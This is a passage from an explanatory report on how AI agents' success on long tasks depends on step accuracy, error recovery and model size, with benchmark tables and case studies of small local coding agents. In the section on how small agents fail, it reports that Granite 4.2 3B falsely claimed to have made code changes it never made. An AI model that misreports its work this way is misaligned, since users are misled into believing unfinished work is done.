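| Success on 200 steps | <0.1% | <0.1% | 2% | 13% | 37% |
| 50% horizon, in steps | 8 | 17 | 34 | 69 | 138 |

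Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to move the shop's website to a new server, which takes 50 steps. The 4B model gets 49 of them right on average, and the 8B model gets 49.5. That small difference raises the chance of a working website from 36% to 61%, because a single mistake, such as one that breaks the payment page, can undo most of the value of the other 49 steps.

If the owner needs 75% success, the smallest usable size is 4B for a 10-step task and 16B for a 50-step task, and no model in the family is usable for 200 steps. Each doubling in size lets the models handle tasks about twice as long at the same success rate. So the threshold a user encounters depends on task length, even though the models don't improve suddenly at any size.

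As with exact-match scoring, the rise on 50-step tasks isn't sharp, because the gains in log-odds shrink with every doubling, from 2.25 to 0.83.

### An experiment on long, easy tasks

A real agent can fail because it lacks knowledge, makes a bad plan or slips while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the last kind of failure. They supplied the knowledge by giving each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. They supplied the plan by giving the model one word per turn, whose number it had to add to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals after those three words are 88, 57 and −7.

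The test covered Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4B, 12B and 27B, each on 100 sequences. The models had to give the total without written reasoning. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though the task needs no extra knowledge and the mid-sized models could already do a single step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, but they chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family. The curve for Qwen3-8B is less reliable than the others because the model often wrote its sum inside the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the rules forbade and the scoring counted as an error.

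Remembering the total seems to be the hard part. The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple formula assumes constant step accuracy, so it can't explain these results. At a constant 99%, a model would last 69 turns, and a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to only 95.5%. Qwen3-32B began close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way, and the measurements confirm this. Carrying forward old mistakes doesn't explain the drop, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

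A model's accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because seeing its own earlier mistakes makes it more likely to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was equally long each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

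With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200B parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had nearly perfect accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning, and this happened even in the very large models.

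A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more probable. The same tendency helps when a user gives a model a few correct examples to imitate. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from context, including patterns of mistakes.

Thinking mode removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than just continue the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works out each new turn more independently. Gemma 3 models that were simply asked to reason step by step still made more errors after a flawed history.

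Other remedies had weaker or narrower effects. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the available context sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped a lot, because a running total depends only on the turn before. The same method could fail for an agent repairing software, which may need something it read a hundred steps earlier.

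Thinking also lets a model complete far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's to one in 1,900. Larger models still lasted longer when they were given ten words per turn and allowed to reason.

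Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told them to check the drafts before answering. On a fairly hard set of Game of 24 puzzles, where the player has to combine four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78% with no draft, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. Qwen3-8B fell from 76% to 33% and then 23%, so size gave little protection here. GPT-5, tested only on mathematics exams, lost at most about 6 points. In most cases, telling models outright that the draft was wrong didn't restore their scores.

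Both findings can be right because they involve different kinds of mistakes. Wrong totals in a list are easy to ignore, and the Qwen3 models' reasoning never referred back to them. A failed solution contains reasoning that the model has to read, and the new answers resembled the failed ones in structure. An agent's history is often more like a failed solution, since it contains failed attempts at the task the agent is still trying to finish.

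Sinha and colleagues also read a published set of failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These figures are rough because deciding whether an agent repeated an earlier mistake or made a new one takes judgement.

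### Agents that recover

The assumption of no recovery is too pessimistic for real agents. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them, or 52%, without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later and then reopened the airline's page.

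Recovery rates vary a lot. They ranged from 46% to 66% for three models on desktop tasks, while GPT-5 recovered from 33% of its errors on web tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on tau2-bench and BFCL, two tests of tool use.

The horizon formula can include recovery. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of its errors, only the rest are fatal, and

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)).

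At 99% step accuracy, recovering from 19% of errors raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 85, and recovering from 52% raises it to about 143. Recovering from 90% would raise it roughly tenfold, as much as raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. These figures are somewhat too high, because recovery takes extra steps that can also fail. If larger models made fewer errors and also recovered from a larger share of them, the two improvements would multiply.

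It isn't clear that larger models recover from errors better than smaller ones. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) measured how often a model took the right action straight after a tool reported an error. When the fault was temporary and the model only had to retry, Qwen3-8B did so 0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 32%. When the model had to correct its call first, the rates were 2% and 23%. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 32B models scored 37% and 42% on temporary faults, and the 7B did better on correctable ones. How the error was presented mattered more than model size. When the software removed the failed call and described the fault in a note in the user's turn, Qwen3-8B took the right action on 100% of temporary faults and 95% of correctable ones.

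Removing a failed call from an agent's history works best if the call changed nothing. If the agent deleted the wrong file, erasing the record doesn't restore the file, and the agent still needs to know it is gone. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from artificial histories, in which errors have no effect on an outside world. It reports that deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context doesn't raise task success.

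Software can also catch errors before they do any harm. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, their system asked a model for answers, each time showing it only what that move required, until one answer was *m* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right one is

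1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*m*).

If each answer is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves and a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using a fairly small model without thinking.

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, and it requires steps small enough that different answers to the same step can be compared. That may be why majority voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with the running total. Most agents' tasks also aren't already divided into a million known steps.

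### The half-life model

For many real tasks, nobody knows how many steps to count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to minutes, using results from METR, an organisation that measures agents by how long their tasks take people. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon *T* is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

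success rate = 2^(−*t* / *T*),

where *t* is the time a person would need. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of the two-hour ones. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the half-life, and the horizon for 99% is about a seventieth.

The half-life model fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. The model fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes.

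Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25.

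Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts, but their evidence is weak. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those that took people 30 minutes to two hours, compared with a predicted 33%. That prediction assumes the longer tasks have four times as many steps, but they took people at least six times as long. If they also have six times as many steps, the prediction drops to 19%, below the actual score. DeepSeek V3 completed 80% of the tasks that took people over two hours, while a constant failure rate per minute of human time predicts at most 17%.

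### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. What changed his mind was a new fit of METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which

success rate = e^(−(*t* / *λ*)^*k*).

Here *λ* sets the timescale and *k* describes how the risk changes. The risk is constant when *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The fitted values of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, *λ* changed a lot but *k* hardly changed.

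The difference is large when an agent must be highly reliable. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. At *k* = 1, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but at *k* = 0.6 only on tasks of up to 3 seconds. On four-hour tasks, the lower value gives a higher success rate, 20% instead of 6%. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

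Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the risk per step appear to fall with task length, even if agents don't become safer as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%, and that these rates never change. Overall success is 79% on 10-step tasks and 46% on 100-step tasks, but a single constant rate that gave 79% on the 10-step tasks would predict only 10% on the 100-step tasks. The risk seems to fall because nearly all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first analysis.

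In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. The curves that suggested a falling risk are equally compatible with a constant or even rising risk within every task. Running the same task several times is more informative because it shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. When Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs, no version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling risk. For several of the strongest models, the results pointed to a rising risk, although in the newer data this pattern disappeared when the analysis included only tasks timed by actual people.

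Even this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, attempted 100 problems eight times each at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, a model from a second family, success on the first 48 steps fell by 32 points when the task continued to step 96.

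A later experiment traced most of the effect in Qwen3-8B to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Errors also came faster in the second half of the task. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to about its level on short tasks. In the first experiment, the share of runs still correct after 48 steps was about 50 points lower than a constant error rate would predict. Chains of arithmetic aren't agent tasks, but they show that step accuracy can depend on task length, even for a model that thinks before answering. A developer who measures step accuracy on short tasks and puts it into the horizon formula may therefore overestimate how long a task the model can complete.

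## At what size do models begin to work as agents?

No single size separates models that work as agents from models that don't. The 4B Qwen3.5 model succeeds in about 80% of simulated customer-service conversations, yet the 27B model completes only 56% of a set of desktop-computer tasks. In September 2026, two models of 8B and 9B could usually make one simple change to a program, while three models of 4B or less never managed it. Those three failed because they never took one of the steps the job required, not because small errors added up over a long task.

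### Customer service

The scores below are from tau2-bench, the customer-service test. The Qwen3.5 scores come from Qwen, and the Gemma 4 scores come from Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B*, a model card that covers the whole family. The figures in brackets are again gains in log-odds per doubling of model size, using effective sizes for the small Gemma models.

| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
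|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 11.6% | 48.8% (1.50) | 79.9% (1.43) | 79.1% (−0.04) | 79.0% (0.00) |

| Gemma 4 | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 24.5% | 42.2% (0.84) | 69.0% (0.79) | 76.9% (0.30) |

Neither family has a sharp gain. Qwen3.5 improves about as steeply from 0.8B to 2B as from 2B to 4B, then stops improving. Gemma 4 improves steadily up to 12B and more slowly after that. If the sizes of E2B and E4B include their lookup tables, Gemma's first two gains become 1.25 and 1.93, which still doesn't meet the twice-as-steep test for a jump.

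The smallest usable size differs greatly between the families. Someone who needs 75% success could use Qwen3.5-4B, but in Gemma 4 they would need the 31B model, which has nearly eight times as many parameters. Qwen's corrections to the airline tasks may explain a little of this difference, but they affect only one of the three kinds of company, so they can hardly account for the 38-point gap between Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma E4B.

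Oddly, every Qwen3.5 model from 4B to 122B scores between 79% and 81.2%. The largest model, the 397B-A17B, reaches 86.7%, and Qwen gives 91.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the test's ceiling doesn't explain the plateau. A more likely explanation is that Qwen trained all these models on similar tasks, and that the 4B was already large enough to get the full benefit of that training.

Scores on VITA-Bench fit that explanation. Its agent also serves a simulated customer, by ordering food or booking travel, but scores keep rising with model size, from 22.0% at 4B to 29.8% at 9B and 41.9% at 27B. So the 4B isn't as good as the 27B at serving customers in general. Qwen hasn't published its training tasks, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Even so, a developer who chose the 4B for its tau2-bench score alone could be disappointed.

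Skill at mathematics doesn't reliably carry over to agentic tasks either. Gemma's 26B A4B beats the 12B by 11 points on AIME, but Google DeepMind reports that it scores 68.2% on tau2-bench, slightly below the 12B.

### Other kinds of agent work

These are Qwen's scores for the whole Qwen3.5 family on six more tests. AndroidWorld, which is new here, measures whether an agent can complete tasks in Android phone apps.

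| Test | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 25.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| AndroidWorld | – | – | 58.6% | 57.8% | 64.2% | 71.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified | – | – | 35.6% | 41.8% | 56.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| VITA-Bench | – | – | 22.0% | 29.8% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 33.6% | 49.7% |
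| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | – | – | 72.4% | 69.2% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | – | – | – | – | 41.6% | 40.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

On BFCL, the function-calling test, the gain per doubling is 0.62 from 0.8B to 2B, 0.27 from 2B to 4B, 0.56 from 4B to 9B, and 0.07 above 9B. The gain from 4B to 9B narrowly counts as sharp because it is just over twice the gain from 2B to 4B, the larger of the two on either side. But the gain from 0.8B to 2B is larger still, so the pattern looks more like a slightly weak 4B model than a jump at 9B. If the 4B model had scored 54% instead of 50.3%, the three models from 2B to 9B would lie on a straight line.

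On OSWorld-Verified, where the agent operates a desktop computer, the gain per doubling of model size grows from 0.22 between 4B and 9B to 0.37 between 9B and 27B. Better accuracy at finding the right button explains little of the gain from 9B to 27B, since scores on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests that skill, improve by only 0.15 per doubling over the same range. The way errors compound over many steps may explain more. If every task took 15 steps and any error made the task fail, the OSWorld-Verified scores at 4B, 9B and 27B would correspond to step accuracies of 93.3%, 94.4% and 96.2%. The 15 steps are an assumption, but the calculation shows how a gain of less than two points per step could raise the completion rate by 14 points between 9B and 27B.

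Whether a model above 27B is worth using also depends on the task. The 122B-A10B does no better than the 27B at fixing software bugs on SWE-bench Verified, but it scores almost 8 points higher on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

Total parameters are a better guide than active parameters to the agent ability of mixture-of-experts models in this family. The 35B-A3B has only 3B active parameters, but it scores within about 3 points of the dense 27B on BFCL, OSWorld-Verified, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It leads the dense 4B by 17 points on BFCL and 19 on OSWorld-Verified. However, it falls 10 points behind the 27B on VITA-Bench.

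Setting a required success rate turns the scores into smallest usable sizes, with the models in order of total parameters:

| Test | 40% needed | 50% needed | 70% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 2B | 4B | 4B |
| BFCL | 2B | 4B | 122B-A10B |
| AndroidWorld | 4B or smaller | 4B or smaller | 35B-A3B |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27B or smaller | 27B or smaller | 27B or smaller |
| OSWorld-Verified | 9B | 27B | none |
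| Terminal-Bench 2 | 27B or smaller | 397B-A17B | none |
| VITA-Bench | 27B | none | none |

The smallest model that scores at least 50% depends on the benchmark. It can be as small as the 4B, but on at least one benchmark none of the eight models reaches 50%. A small change in the required score can also change the answer a lot, since the 2B misses 50% on tau2-bench by about one point and the 397B-A17B misses it on VITA-Bench by 0.3 points.

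Some entries depend partly on luck. On AndroidWorld, the 35B-A3B is the only model above 70%, ahead of two larger models. The test has 116 tasks, so its lead over the 122B-A10B is only five or six tasks. A second round of testing could easily reverse their order.

### One code change, attempted ten times

A benchmark average can hide how consistently a model does any one task. Simon Couch, who works on coding agents for users of the programming language R, instead gave each model the same task ten times. *Local models are not there (yet)* (2025) concluded that the models he could run on a laptop couldn't yet drive a coding agent. He repeated the test in April 2026 for *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* and in September for *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*.

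The task is a refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The agent has to find certain lines in a function, move them into a new helper function and replace them with a call to it. The harness then runs tests on the result. A programmer would find this easy, but the agent has to search a project, read the right file and edit it correctly through tools.

| Date of test | Model | Passes in 10 runs | 95% interval |
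|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 0 | 0–31% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 0–31% |
| | Mistral 3.1 24B | 0 | 0–31% |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 9 | 55–100% |
| | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 9 | 55–100% |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 8 | 44–97% |
| | Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 | 26–88% |
| | Qwen3.8 4B Distill | 0 | 0–31% |
| | Granite 4.2 3B | 0 | 0–31% |
| | LFM 2.5 2.6B | 0 | 0–31% |

The intervals, which aren't Couch's own, give the range of true success rates consistent with each result. They are wide because each model had only ten runs. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all ten runs in about 3% of such tests. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the models that passed six, eight and nine times from one another, but enough to distinguish them from the models that never passed. The intervals also account only for chance variation on this one task. A different refactor,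 or the same one in another programming language, could give different results.

The best evidence that size matters comes from IBM's Granite, the only family with two sizes in the September test. Couch used the same harness, low thinking setting and compression for both models. The 8B passed eight times and the 3B never did. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The smallest usable Granite size for this task is therefore above 3B, and 8B may be enough, depending on the success rate required.

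The rise from zero passes in December to nine in April is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems, because the April models had more total parameters than the three December models in the table. Couch also ran Qwen3 Coder 30B in December, and it passed seven times, but he judged it far too slow for interactive use on a laptop. Going from seven passes to nine at about the same size could easily be luck. Still, newer training must have lowered the threshold, because an 8B model now passes a test that models of 14B to 24B failed nine months earlier.

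Couch warns against treating the test as a general ranking. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than any in the table, passed only five times with its thinking set to the minimum.

### How small agents fail

Notes on the September runs, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote, describe what each model did when it failed.

| Model | Failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 4B Distill | 10 | Made no tool calls at all; replied with a suggested function, sometimes in invalid R |
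| Granite 4.2 3B | 10 | Made 68 calls, all to read files or update its plan; never called an editing tool, but usually reported that it had made the change |
| LFM 2.5 2.6B | 10 | Made 165 calls, some with malformed arguments; mixed up two file names that differ only in a hyphen and an underscore; sometimes created duplicate or invalid files; ran for about 20 minutes in two attempts |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 4 | Left the file unchanged twice; made edits that failed the tests twice |
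| Granite 4.2 8B | 2 | Left the file unchanged once; once ran for 59 minutes until it had filled its context, leaving code that R couldn't read |

The horizon formula uses the same accuracy for every step, so it doesn't describe the smallest models well. Granite 4.2 3B seems to have had almost no chance of getting the edit step right, so doing better at the other steps wouldn't have helped. A threshold can therefore come from a single missing skill as well as from many small errors.

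False reports of success are a separate problem because they hide the failure from the user. Anyone who relied on Granite 4.2 3B's last message would usually have believed that the work was done. The tests caught these failures, but many office tasks have no such check.

The larger models failed less because they made fewer errors and repaired more of them. Ornith 1.5 9B, for example, passed six runs even though many of its edits broke the code or duplicated parts of it. It often kept running the tests until it had fixed the damage, and it made 270 tool calls in total, or 27 per run.

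Size alone can't explain why the Qwen3.8 4B Distill made no tool calls, because Qwen3.5-4B scores 80% on tau2-bench's customer-service tasks, which also require them. The distilled model came from another developer, and Couch had to switch off its thinking because it used up its 4,096-token allowance on a short riddle. Either could explain the failure. All five models in the September test also ran in a compressed form, with each parameter stored in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which may have hurt some more than others.

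Software is another possible cause. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, says in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that most problems with local models come from the harness and the way software builds the prompt. A model learns to write tool calls in one exact format. If the software expects a slightly different one, a capable model can look as if it never tried to call a tool. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence about size than a score of 20%, which at least shows that the software works.

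### What goes wrong at around 30B

A model that can make one simple edit may still be unreliable on slightly larger jobs. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, spent several weeks with such models and tried them on two small tasks involving bar charts, first by hand and then in repeated automatic runs (*Experiences with local models for coding*, 2026).

One of Böckeler's tasks was to add a chart of visitors' countries to a script, which meant changing a single file. On her first laptop, Qwen's 35B mixture-of-experts model solved it in two of seven runs. In the other five, it drew the chart but left out the country names. On a second laptop, with the same model settings, it failed only once. Böckeler had expected the machines to differ in speed but not in quality, and calls the result a mystery. If she also did seven runs on the second laptop, a gap that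 large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference may not be due to the laptops.

The other task was to sort an existing chart and add running percentages along its axis. Gemma 4 26B A4B did this correctly when she tried it by hand but then failed all three automatic runs, while the Qwen model passed both of its runs. The agents could have opened a browser to check the chart, but none did.

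These failures differ from those of the 3B and 4B models. The larger models found and edited the file, and most of the program worked, but they missed one detail of the request and didn't look at the result. In everyday use, Böckeler found the Qwen model often adequate for short scripts and small, precisely described changes, but a game it built from a larger model's plan broke once the logic became complex. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka is more positive and finds that mixture-of-experts models of about 30B can solve challenging problems. He included Gemma 4 E2B only to show that smaller models can't trivially solve the same tasks.

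### Nemotron at 30B and 120B

Tessl's *How Small Can an Agent Model Get?* (2026) compares two sizes on far more tasks. Tessl, which supplies tools for software agents, gave NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 30B and Super 120B close to a thousand coding tasks each, with the same harness and judges for both. Each model did every task once with and once without a "skill", a written guide to that kind of job. The judges gave one score for reaching the goal and another for following the prescribed method.

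| | Nano 30B | with skill | Super 120B | with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 46.6% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 69.3% |
| Instruction-following | 19.0% | 26.0% | 31.3% | 49.2% |
| Runs with an overall score below 25 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 22% |

Tessl concludes that models begin to work as agents at a threshold size rather than improving gradually as they grow, but a comparison of two model sizes can't establish that. The log-odds of goal completion rise by about 0.45 per doubling of model size, which is an ordinary rate of improvement, and the 30B model's completion rate of 46.6% is already well above zero.

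The claim that mediocre runs are rare is also doubtful. With skills, the 120B scored 75 or more on 40% of tasks, below 25 on 22%, and in between on 38%. The 30B scored 75 or more on 11%, below 25 on 38%, and in between on 51%. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, half would fall in that middle range, so the 30B's results aren't especially divided into high and low scores. Size clearly did change the balance between good and bad runs. On 163 tasks, the 120B produced a usable result while the 30B got almost nothing.

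Even the runs below 25 aren't all complete failures. The overall score is

(4 × instruction-following + 3 × goal completion) / 7,

so a run that reached half of its goal but followed none of the prescribed steps would score 21. An agent without the skill often has no way of knowing those steps.

The skills raised the 120B's instruction-following by 17.9 points and the 30B's by 7.0, and the 120B's gain is still larger in log-odds. In one extreme case, a guide to a location-search service raised the 120B's instruction-following by 76 points and the 30B's by 1. Goal completion improved more for the 30B, by 4.7 points compared with 0.9 for the 120B. Tessl explains that the 120B could already finish most of the tasks, while the 30B often lacked the ability to act on the guidance. Guidance also lengthened the 30B's average run from 24.7 turns to 29.9. The 30B costs about half as much per task,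 but its failed runs offset part of that saving.

Tessl's business is supplying skills, so it has an interest in finding that they work. That interest is less likely to bias the comparison between the two sizes, because the result also holds without skills. Tessl has published the tasks, so others can check them.

The weakest part of the study is its opening example, a 12B Nemotron model that returned nothing the judges could score in any run. Tessl takes this as a sign that a 12B model is too small to run an agent's loop at all. But Granite 4.2 8B, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B can all run one, and Gemma scores 69% on tau2-bench. A complete failure like Nemotron's may instead come from a fault in the set-up, such as a mismatch between the model's tool-call format and the harness. Tessl describes no test that would rule this out.

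### The same task at several sizes

Studies that run many models from one family on the same task give better evidence about size. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests whether agents keep track of changes in a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. After some of the agent's commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. An agent that saw beta.log unlocked at the start and has since read two announcements about it should conclude that it is unlocked again.

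The researchers ran Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B, with at least 300 episodes for each size and setting. Some agents reasoned before each command and others had to answer directly. The main measure was the share of move and delete attempts that were on a locked file. For the 8B model, this was 22.8% without reasoning and 2.3% with it.

Mouseli and Moayedi report that direct agents improved gradually with size, while reasoning agents improved sharply between 1.7B and 4B. Qwen3.5's scores on the HMMT mathematics exams jump at a similar size, which suggests that both jumps may depend on written reasoning becoming reliable. But the difference in improvement between the two kinds of agent is modest in percentage points. Reasoning lowered the violation rate by 15.7 points at 1.7B and by 20.3 at 4B, so the rate for reasoning agents fell only about 5 points more than the rate for direct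 agents between those sizes. The confidence intervals for the two reductions also overlap widely. The difference may be clearer in log-odds, because the reasoning agents' violation rate comes close to zero.

A low violation rate doesn't make a model a useful agent, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The 0.6B model made so few attempts that its violation rate is very uncertain. The researchers therefore also counted complete successes, in which the agent archived every unlocked log, left the report locked and broke no rule. Reasoning increased complete successes at every size except 0.6B.

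Even a model that reasons did worse when the task was twice as long. When the 8B model had sixteen turns instead of eight, and seven lock changes instead of three, its violation rate rose from 2.7% to 4.8% on matching episodes, and complete successes fell from 74% to 67%. Most of the extra violations came late in the episode.

A model can also become useful without any jump. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents on requests such as "I want to become a guitarist". The agent searches a catalogue of about 63,000 musical products and returns three to seven items, such as a guitar, a tuner and a case. Its score is the share of a hidden list that it returns. Each list contains products that one real customer rated highly within the same week. Scores are low because a different but equally suitable guitar earns no credit.

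With thinking on, Qwen3.5's score over 1,960 requests rose steadily from about 1.6% at 0.8B to 9.3% at 27B. Aouali and colleagues also wrote a fixed program that used the same search tools without a language model, and it scored 4.42%. The agents beat it only from about 4B upwards. A shop would gain nothing from the 0.8B or 2B agent, since the program finds more of the right products, so 4B is a threshold for this use even though scores don't jump there.

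That threshold depends on the program as much as on the models. If a better program had scored 8%, the 4B agent would have scored lower. On clothing, the same kind of program scores only 0.70%, and even an older Qwen3-8B without thinking beats it, at 1.11%. The score of the best alternative that needs no language model is a more meaningful threshold than a round number such as 50%, but the result applies only to that task and that alternative.

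Accuracy on web research shows a similarly smooth rise with model size. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, built the AgentFounder models by further training Qwen3 base models on text about planning searches and choosing tools, before the usual post-training. The models answer difficult questions by searching, reading pages and running code, with up to 128 tool calls per question. Average accuracy was 20.4% at 1B, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B.

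In log-odds, these scores rise by 0.32 and then 0.23 per doubling of model size, with no sign of a jump. Qwen3 has no 1B model, so "1B" may be a rounded label for the 1.7B, which would make the first gain about 0.52 per doubling. The 30B is a mixture of experts with 3B active parameters, yet it outscores the dense 4B, so this is another case in which total parameters predict scores better than active parameters do.

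Su and colleagues also compared AgentFounder with much larger general-purpose models on the same tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 43.0%, below the 30B model. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 29.6%, below the 4B model.

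## What besides size decides where the threshold lies?

Better training can make a small model as good as an older one many times its size. On tau2-bench, the customer-service test, Qwen3.5-4B scores 79.9%, while a model from the previous Qwen generation with almost 60 times as many parameters scores 58.5%. On most other tests, better training has reduced the model size needed by less, and factual knowledge has improved least. The software around a model also matters, because it can make a capable model look useless.

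### Old scores from smaller models

Qwen reports scores for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model from the previous generation. For each test, the table shows the smallest Qwen3.5 model that does at least as well. SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level questions in many subjects. The OSWorld score is for the older model's vision version.

| Test | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Smallest Qwen3.5 model to match it |
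|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 58.5% | 4B (79.9%) |
| BFCL | 54.8% | 9B (66.1%) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.1% | 9B (41.8%) |
| VITA-Bench | 31.6% | 27B (41.9%) |
| HMMT November 2025 | 89.5% | 27B (89.8%) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 75.1% | 27B (80.7%) |
| SuperGPQA | 64.9% | 27B (65.6%) |

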